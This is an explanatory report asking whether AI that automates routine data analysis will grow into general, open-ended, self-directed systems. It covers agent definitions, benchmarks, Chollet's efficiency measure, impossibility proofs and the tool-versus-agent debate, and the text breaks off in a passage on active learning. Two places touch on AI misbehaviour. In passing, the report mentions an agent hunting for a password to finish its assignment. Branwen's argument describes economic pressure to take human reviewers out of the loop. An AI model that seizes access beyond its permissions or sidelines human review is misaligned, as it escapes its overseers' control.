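# Will AI that automates routine analysis become open-ended, self-directed intelligence?

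## What the question asks: routine analysis, general problem solving and self-direction

Much of the work that organisations give to computers is routine analysis, in which someone has fixed the question, the data and the steps in advance so that a rule can repeat the job. Payroll checks and monthly sales reports are examples. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane based a well-known account of automation on tasks of roughly this sort. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own, now do a good deal of this work without anyone writing out the rules. Their spread has raised the questions of whether such systems will come to solve problems that nobody has specified for them and whether they will choose their own problems.

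The question combines three possible changes. First, AI could become more *general*, able to do or quickly learn to do a wider range of tasks. Second, it could move from specified problems to unspecified ones, which is roughly what people mean when they call a system open-ended. Third, it could become *self-directed*, choosing which goals to pursue rather than only how to reach a goal that someone else has set. People often wrongly treat evidence of one of these changes as evidence of all three.

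### How the systems are made and tested

A developer builds a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network (a program with billions of numbers that can be changed) predicts the next word in passages of text, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting words well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as of grammar.

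*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the system makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the developer need not supply example answers. A *verifiable reward* is a score from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or a piece of software passes a test. Automatic checks take little effort to run, so a model can practise on an enormous scale, but they exist only for some tasks. Researchers are therefore interested in *transfer*, which is when training on some tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set.

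A *bounded task* has a stated goal and a known way to tell whether the solver has reached it. In an *open-ended task*, the solver must also work out what the problem is or what would count as a good answer. A *judgement task* has a result that nobody can check quickly or automatically, so experts must assess it. Many open-ended tasks are judgement tasks, but some judgement tasks are not open-ended. For example, a lawyer who asks for a two-page summary of a contract has specified the task quite fully, but someone still has to read the summary to judge whether it is good.

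In this report, an *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software executes it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The loop lets the model take many steps towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of the term. They compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses the result (systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), with Anthropic's, which stresses control of the process (models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage"). Neither definition requires an agent to choose its own task.

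Older definitions of an agent differ on whether it must pursue its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collect seven of these definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Franklin and Graesser (1997) describe a system acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) describes systems that act to meet their design objectives. A thermostat with enough sensors might be an agent under Wooldridge's definition, but it is unclear whether even today's commercial agents meet Franklin and Graesser's.

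Researchers compare systems with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some researchers report a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Scoring rules are easiest to write for bounded tasks, so there is more evidence about those than about the open-ended, self-directed work that this report is concerned with.

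### One change without the others

A system can be high in skill and low in generality, or the reverse. Pocket calculators beat every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models, as Musser notes, were general but barely articulate. Generality and autonomy can also differ within a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on separate scales, including generality and autonomy, by which they mean acting without outside direction or control. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, gets 1 for generality and 3 for autonomy. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 3 and 2, and a Waymo self-driving car gets 2 and 4. Although the car is the most autonomous of the three, its purpose is still to take passengers where they want to go.

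On another scale, goal complexity, a system gets the top grade if it can both generate its own goals and interpret underspecified objectives. Grouping these abilities is reasonable for regulators, since both make behaviour hard to predict, but the present question requires separating them. For example, a consultant with a vague brief has to interpret the objective, but the client still chose the subject of the brief.

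Some writers also merge generality with self-direction when they arrange the changes as a series of stages. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, describes four stages, from narrow systems through automated and adaptive ones to general ones, and only the last form their own goals, so self-direction comes with generality or after it. Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, does not show that a narrow system can direct itself. It picks its own intermediate goals inside a single game, using a language model to propose the next task and storing the skills that work. But its designers instructed it to propose tasks, and the proposals come from a general-purpose language model with broad knowledge from outside Minecraft. It is easier to find a general system that does not direct itself, such as a chatbot that can answer questions in every academic field but does nothing until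 someone types.

### One sales dataset, handled five ways

Suppose a grocery chain records the units sold, price, supplier and stock for each product in each shop every day. Its sales this October were lower than last October. The table below shows what people and software each contribute as the chain hands more of the work to software.

| Who or what handles the data | Question | Method | Test of success |
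|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed monthly script | A manager, once, when ordering the report | A programmer | The programmer: totals must match the accounts |
| A model answering a stated question ("Which region fell most?") | An analyst | The model | Settled in advance: one figure is right |
| An agent told to find out why sales fell | A manager, in outline | The agent | Partly open: the explanation must survive checks that someone has yet to devise |
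| An agent told to find something worth knowing | The agent, within the data it receives | The agent | The judgement of whoever reads the result |
| A system that decides unprompted that sales are worth studying | The system | The system | The system, at least at first |

The step from the second row to the third is larger than it looks. A short database query can show which region's sales fell most, but explaining why they fell requires a list of possible causes, and the data may not include the true one. Statisticians call this kind of work exploratory data analysis, and it produces hypotheses that deserve further attention. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this work in a simulated supply chain where some producers ship bad batches. No column in the data records this, and the damage shows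 only in later orders and sales. The agent must name the pairs of supplier and product responsible. Its score is the number of pairs that appear on both its list and the true list, divided by the number that appear on either. The researchers can compute this score because they built the simulation and know which pairs caused the damage, whereas the manager of the grocery chain has no true list to check against.

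In the fourth row, the difficulty shifts to scoring. InsightBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs each of 100 business datasets with a loose goal and a list of expected findings. As *DataSage* (2025) points out, it tests forming questions as well as answering them, although a goal such as "Find discrepancies and imbalances in the distribution of incidents across categories" already supplies part of the question. The expected findings are also unreliable. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticises the benchmark for poorly conceived objectives and redundant findings. *DataSTORM* (2026) examined 20 expected findings that its own system had matched badly and traced 45% of the mismatches to errors in the answer key, such as remarks about printers in data that mentioned none. An agent would also get no credit for discovering something true and important that the key left out.

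The fifth row needs the most care because "unprompted" is ambiguous. The monthly script also runs unprompted, with nobody at the keyboard. In *Data Agents*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) propose levels of autonomy from 0 to 5 that match the example fairly well. A level 1 system answers questions, a level 2 system carries out procedures inside a workflow that people designed, and a level 3 system designs its own workflow from a high-level request, under supervision. A level 4 agent monitors an organisation's data continuously and finds problems and opportunities without explicit instructions. Luo and colleagues call levels 4 and 5 speculative, and they list "intrinsic motivation and task discovery" among the open problems.

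But even a working level 4 agent would not settle whether AI that automates analysis will become self-directed. If the grocery chain installs a system to watch all its data and raise whatever matters to the business, and the system picks out sales, it has discovered a task that serves a goal the chain gave it. Self-direction in the strict sense requires that no standing instruction made sales matter. Level 5 does not meet this requirement either, because the agent invents new methods of analysis, which are still means to a goal.

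### A formal definition of open-endedness

The word "open-ended" also has a technical use, which applies to a stream of outputs where the definition above applies to a task. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who watches a system produce one item after another and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

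- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict further on.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later item easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, since an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs novel but couldn't learn from it, an engineering student could learn from it, and a sufficiently knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it. The answer also depends on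 the time span considered. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that practises on a huge supply of simulated games, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its novelty levels off.

Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But Go is a tightly bounded task, and AlphaGo's only goal was to win, so a system can be open-ended in this sense without being general or self-directed. They class the large pretrained models of 2024 as general but not open-ended, arguing that anyone who could model the fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised. This argument assumes that the models learn only from fixed data. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on new data and the endless variety of user inputs might weaken that assumption. Reinforcement learning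 also gives a model experience that no fixed collection of text contained.

### The dispute over "AGI"

The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no agreed meaning along these lines. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents the remark alongside OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

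Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced three days later that AGI had arrived. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) recounts that ARC Prize, the group behind a benchmark on which Astra did very well, said it was making no such claim. That benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without telling it the rules or the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the group's standard set-up and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, which lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are genuine, but the first measures the model and the second measures the model together with a set-up fitted specially to it.

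More test results won't settle this kind of dispute, because the parties are measuring different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against rival families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based on task performance but failed under three others: Google DeepMind's graded levels, a definition from the psychology of human mental abilities, and François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim couldn't be judged without data on the replacement of workers. The experts whom Musser interviewed disagree just as widely. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first language models, while Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher,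 thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading than today's models do.

OpenAI's charter definition requires breadth and autonomy in doing the work, but a system could meet it in full while people set all of its goals.

### What would count as evidence

Breadth counts towards generality however a developer achieves it, but how it arose matters a good deal for predicting what comes next. Kriuk distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to a new one without human redesign, and the second is the better guide. If training on one family of tasks improves a model's performance on a quite different family, or the model learns an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples, that is evidence that its abilities are really widening. If each new competence needs its own training data and engineers, the developers are doing the generalising. Scores that fall when testers replace public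 questions with fresh ones are also evidence against real widening, since the public questions may have been in the training text.

A fair test of open-endedness keeps the data the same and makes the instructions less specific. Łabędzki and colleagues did this on a small scale by running the same simulation with a short prompt and with an unambiguous one. An agent that does well only with the unambiguous prompt relies on the prompt's writer for details that an open-ended agent would supply itself. An agent's findings also count as evidence of open-endedness if they hold up on data it never saw, or if experts who don't know their origin agree that they answer a question worth asking. Reports whose conclusions change from one run to the next count as evidence against it, even if they are fluent.

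Self-direction is the hardest of the three to observe. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, judge that current agents still depend on outside instructions and cannot maintain their own goals over extended interactions. A system would be evidence against that judgement if it took up a goal that nobody's instructions made relevant, returned to it in different settings, and kept to it even when doing so reduced its reward or went against a request. Unrequested behaviour is not enough. An agent that hunts for a password to finish its assignment may be alarming, but it has chosen a means, not a goal. Goals that change with small changes in a prompt's wording are also poor evidence, since the wording may be producing them. Inactivity is hard to interpret too. Developers train commercial models to wait for instructions,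 so a model that does nothing when left alone may lack the capacity to set goals or may have learned to wait.

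## Arguments about whether narrow skill leads to general skill

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether success at one task brings a machine closer to succeeding at tasks in general. The dispute is about generality, not self-direction. Some argue only that narrow success is poor evidence of general ability, while others make the much stronger claim that learning from data could never produce general ability in practice.

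### The first-step fallacy

When a machine does something impressive, people often call it a first step towards general AI. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects examples that run from the chess computer Deep Blue to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. It runs as follows:

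1. A system performs a narrow task well.
2. Narrow skill and general intelligence lie on one continuum.
3. So the system has moved some way towards general intelligence.

Dreyfus and Mitchell reject the second premise. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the premise to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Dreyfus and Mitchell argue that AI lacks common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing it. Mitchell's evidence is mostly historical. The expert systems of the 1980s followed rules that specialists supplied, and they failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. Later neural networks often learned shortcuts, meaning statistical patterns that gave the right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons.

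The objection succeeds against the argument as stated. Getting from the first line to the third requires showing that this skill draws on something other tasks also need. But the monkey analogy can't show that a given skill won't lead to general skill. It is persuasive because everyone already knows that trees and rockets have nothing to do with each other, whereas people disagree about whether predicting text is more like a tree or an early rocket.

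Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied to Mitchell along these lines. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought GPT-3's *few-shot learning* made it misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. A user could put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, and the model would often carry on correctly with no further training. Deep Blue could do nothing comparable. Few-shot learning is a small amount of the ability that critics of the first-step argument had found missing, so it gives the argument the premise it needs.

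*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a blog post from the same year, accepts that the fallacy is real but raises a second objection, that the methods behind narrow successes carry over to other problems. After solving chess, for example, researchers could apply similar techniques to other problems that a program can tackle by searching through possible moves. That is true, but the researchers transferred the techniques, and the chess program itself learned nothing new. The objection is therefore a reason to expect that researchers will build more narrow systems with less effort. The same post guesses that GPT-3 was about 1% of the way to general intelligence and chess programs 0.001%. The post admits that these numbers are made up, and they only make sense if intelligence lies on a single scale, which Dreyfus and Mitchell deny.

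Mitchell's recent work is largely about measurement. In the abstract of *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, she says that AI systems have exceeded human performance on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle in unhumanlike ways on real tasks that call for the same abilities. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Quanta Magazine, she says that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and warns of the mistake made with a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. Two 2026 papers by Mitchell and her colleagues continue this work, one on how systems acquire skills and the other on distinguishing a good score from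 the competence it is supposed to show. On this view, current systems may have some general ability, but their scores don't establish how much. This is a more cautious claim than the first-step fallacy argument, and harder to refute.

Others think the scores are enough to show general intelligence. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, reports an argument that language models already have it, partly because "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence." If an interviewer would call a person intelligent after an hour's conversation, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine that has passed hundreds of exams.

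### Intelligence as efficient learning

Skill at chess is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have learned to, using abilities that would also have been useful for many other tasks. A program may have reached the same skill without such abilities.

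Chollet describes two such routes. A developer can give a system skill through *priors*, which are knowledge built in from the start, or through *experience*, which is training data. His clearest example is a lookup table that stores a good response to every situation it has seen and handles a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, this table could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to generalise, and more data would not change that. Human chess players use planning, memory and study, so researchers in the 1970s expected that a chess champion would need all of these. Deep Blue played at that level without most of them, so the fact that people can use general abilities to learn chess doesn't show that chess requires those abilities.

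So skill at a task that the developers knew in advance is not evidence of intelligence, according to Chollet, unless one also knows what it cost. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

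Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the person measuring places on solving it. C is a *curriculum*, the sequence of training experiences the system goes through, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that end in success, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

The other three terms depend on *algorithmic complexity*. The complexity H(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task.

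- P, the priors, is the share of S that the system already contains before training: [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
- E, the experience, adds up the relevant new information about S in each piece of training data, again as a share of H(S).
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of S still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training data.

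Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both points is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". If the shortest rule that fit the known points also worked on all new ones, the task would have zero generalisation difficulty and would add nothing to the score.

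Two systems could both reach 90% accuracy at sorting customer complaints, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. They would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. The table below gives invented but possible values of Chollet's terms for these two systems and for a third, which needed only ten examples because an engineer had already written most of the solution into it. The values assume that ω is 1 and that each system has a single curriculum.

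| | Ten examples | Ten million examples | Ten examples, solution mostly built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Contribution to I | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The first system scores about 200 times as high as the second. The second scores lower because its ten million examples cover most of the situations it will meet, which leaves little to generalise to, and because its experience is very large. Experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts information again each time a slow learner meets it without absorbing it. He does not count noise, or repetition of what the system has already learned, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine the result. The third system shows another reason not to judge systems by the number of examples.

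This complicates Ngo's point about GPT-3. A language model that learns a task from ten examples has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Chollet's scheme counts whatever a system contains at the start of a task as its priors, including anything relevant it learned in pretraining. The model resembles the third column if its training text included thousands of similar tasks, but the first if the task is really new, since Chollet's measure hardly penalises a system for irrelevant knowledge. Few-shot learning is therefore evidence of generality to the extent that the tasks differ from the training data, and outsiders can seldom check how much they differ.

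Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet proposes approximations. To compare two systems in practice, he suggests choosing systems with similar priors, testing them on the same range of tasks, and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill that both can attain. In his benchmark, ARC, the test-taker solves coloured-grid puzzles by working out a rule from about three examples. The puzzles are designed to require only what developmental psychologists think infants are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

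The measure has had a mixed reception. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Aguilera Briones warns that in practice the approach may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, finds that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as confirmation of Chollet's approach. The finding does confirm that accuracy hides large differences, but the survey's figures come from an analysis of cost. Chollet's formula measures the efficient use of information, which he treats as separate from the efficient use of computation.

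Chollet agrees with Dreyfus and Mitchell about chess, but he thinks AI has been slowly climbing a "spectrum of generalization". Even human intelligence is general only up to a point. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Chollet sees no reason in principle why machines could not match or exceed the human range, but he objects to judging their place on the spectrum by their skill at known tasks.

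### Skills that stop changing after training

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little new data. It says that current systems learn slowly and then stop learning, because developers fix their internal numbers before release. It predicts that larger versions will have the same defect and so will not be generally intelligent, however many skills they accumulate. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

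Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of players at StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay compares this with a human professional who plays for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, a large overestimate that still comes to only 23 years of play. By this estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. People also keep learning, and some leading players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the few hundred people at its level played it repeatedly and found its weaknesses.

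The comparison breaks Chollet's rule that the systems being compared should have similar priors. A human player can already see, understands objects and rivals, and has usually played other games for years. AlphaStar started with none of this, although imitating human games made up for some of it. A fair ratio might still be large, but nobody knows whether it is 2,500, and a ratio for one game-playing system is weak evidence about a language model with broad pretraining.

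A language model can also gain skills during use while its internal numbers stay fixed, because its input changes. If a user explains a new accounting rule in the prompt, the model can often apply it immediately. This is learning in a weak sense, because the model loses the rule when the conversation ends. Software can store what the model worked out and supply it again later, as Voyager does with its Minecraft skills. Whether such notes can replace the lasting learning that people do is an open question, and it matters a lot for jobs that take years to learn.

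The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the increase developers had already made in reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That is a serious obstacle to further scaling, but it would not prevent progress through more efficient methods. The essay acknowledges that efficiency has been improving, though too slowly in its view. Its claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field is now out of date, since AI has contributed to new results in mathematics, which the Quanta Magazine interview with Mitchell discusses. Slow learning evidently doesn't prevent a system from going beyond its training data in at least some fields, but it remains a good reason to doubt that a system will cope where data are scarce and the work keeps changing.

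### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

None of the arguments so far rules out a general system that learns from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have a mathematical proof that no one could build such a system in practice. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. They then argue that no engineer could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

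They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs, each with a situation s and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this condition:

Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. On the right, the fraction is the probability that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin, where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than guesswork, and her method only has to find such a program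 some of the time.

The proof supposes that she has a fast method and derives a contradiction:

1. Consider an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning roughly that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time.
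2. Give the puzzle's samples to Dr Ingenia's method, as if they were human situations and behaviours.
3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

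Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single substantial capacity such as language or reasoning. They also apply the result to narrow systems. If engineers could build each piece of human cognition separately and then join the pieces in a reasonable time, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

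Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. The puzzle's samples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it is highly structured. People who play chess follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable responses to a position. Dr Ingenia's method might work well on human data but fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction.

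To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no system can practically learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also imply that no system can practically learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

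Finding out whether a logical formula can be true is hard in general but easy when each of its clauses has only two terms, so the hardness of the general problem doesn't settle how hard a given formula is. Similarly, Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no fast method can learn from every possible source, but to reach their conclusion they would also need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. That would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

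One way to repair the proof might be to point to parts of human behaviour that really are unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that such cases are unnatural, and that people usually write down the intermediate steps when they carry out complicated procedures, which could make the learning easier. A repair would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits images, and there may or may not be one that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that the opposite claim, that learning human-like intelligence is feasible, is also unproven.

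His objection defeats the proof as it stands. Even a repaired version would be less relevant to generality than it seems, because the formal condition measures resemblance to people. In a chess position where every human would overlook the winning move, a program that finds it counts as a failure, even though such a program could be general without being at all human-like.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would require a model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue for an impossibility, but they grant that thinking is computation. The essay's opponents reply that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The essay rejects this reply, but one can also object that AGI doesn't need a model of the brain, or of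 anything comparably complex. Developers don't write down equations for a conversation before they train a system to hold one. The essay needs to show that training must fail wherever explicit modelling fails, which is hard to believe when trained systems succeed at tasks that resist such modelling, such as translation.

### Two routes to a general system

If narrow skill is poor evidence of generality but nothing proves generality impossible, the outcome depends on how developers train their systems. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo distinguished two approaches. In the *task-based* approach, developers train a system on each task separately. He compared this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. In the *generalisation-based* approach, developers train a system broadly so that it can do new tasks with little or no training on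 them. His examples were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then do many language tasks.

Ngo expected the second approach to matter more for work such as running a company. A chief executive makes a few large decisions whose results take years to appear, so no developer could collect millions of examples. A system that did the job well would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere. He supported the approach with an analogy to evolution, noting that humans can do mathematics even though their ancestors were selected only for survival and reproduction.

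An obvious weakness of the analogy with human evolution is that evolution produced millions of species and only one of them does mathematics. Perhaps some special feature of human ancestors' surroundings was necessary, such as competition within large social groups. Ngo considered this and thought developers could reproduce most such features in artificial training, which is plausible but was a conjecture. The human example shows that broad ability can come from training for something else, but not how often it does.

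The distinction helps explain why the two sides in the first-step dispute fail to address each other's arguments. "Narrow" can describe either a system's objective or the range of situations in which it pursues that objective. Chess is narrow in both respects. Predicting the next word is a single objective, but the text covers law, cooking, computer programs and family quarrels, and predicting it well requires many different abilities. The monkey analogy fits chess much better than next-word prediction.

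In practice, developers can also combine the two approaches by pretraining a model broadly and then training it on particular tasks. It may be impossible for outsiders to tell which stage produced a new ability. If the task training produced it, further progress where data and automatic checks run out would depend on skills transferring from the trained tasks.

A script that totals a grocery chain's sales will not become general by totalling more of them. A language model that answers the same question gets whatever generality it has from pretraining on text about other subjects, before it is given the task. The spread of AI through routine analysis is therefore not evidence that a general system is developing out of that work. Nor does the failure of older scripts to become general show that a general system is impossible. The arguments in this section show that general ability cannot be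 inferred from narrow success, but they do not rule it out. Only experiments can measure how far training on some tasks carries over to others.

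## Arguments about whether tools turn into systems that set their own goals

Even if training produces a general system, that system might only answer questions, leaving people to decide what to ask and how to act on the answers. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that this should be the default picture of advanced AI. He complained that the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, simply assumed that a very capable system would be an agent, acting on the world to maximise some quantity.

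### A tool that only reports

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the user can follow or ignore. He described tools and agents as programs that differ only in their second step:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data.
2. In a tool, summarise the calculation for the user, including good alternatives. In an agent, execute the action.

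If programmers can separate scoring the options from acting on them, they can always write software that reports the results instead of acting. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this separation. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves scoring options before acting on any.

Some people objected that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could show its user what to collect and why, and that people could let it collect particular kinds of data without approval once experience showed this to be safe. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that the remedy would then be security measures against unsafe agents rather than a theory of how to give agents good goals. That may be a fair answer about what a charity should work on, but it does little to show that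 AI will stay a tool, because people could still choose to build agents even if tools were a safe option.

### The advantages of acting

The writer Gwern Branwen built on the point about rivalry in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents learn better than tools and are worth more to their users.

The economic argument is that as software gets faster, its owner gains more by taking people out of the process, because the slowest step limits the speed of the whole. Suppose that an analysis takes nine hours and a person needs another hour to review it and act on it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If software then cuts the analysis to six minutes, the person accounts for 60 of the remaining 66 minutes, and removing them makes the process eleven times as fast.

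People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 mistakes by the humans increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the same change elsewhere, but Branwen expects the pressure for it to remain.

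A less familiar argument is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and what to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then surpassed the best players by playing against itself and reaching positions that its human data never contained. A robot arm learning to grip depends even more on acting. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that collection would have nothing to learn from. An arm that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again will eventually learn to grip.

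Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can imitate a tool by only communicating. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to hold back. It also compares the best possible systems, not the ones developers can afford, and Branwen grants that agents are harder to build and can take far more computing power to train.

### A thousand labels or ten

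Research on *active learning* has a precise version of Branwen's claim about choosing data. The key idea, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), is that a program can reach greater accuracy with fewer labelled examples if it is allowed to choose them.

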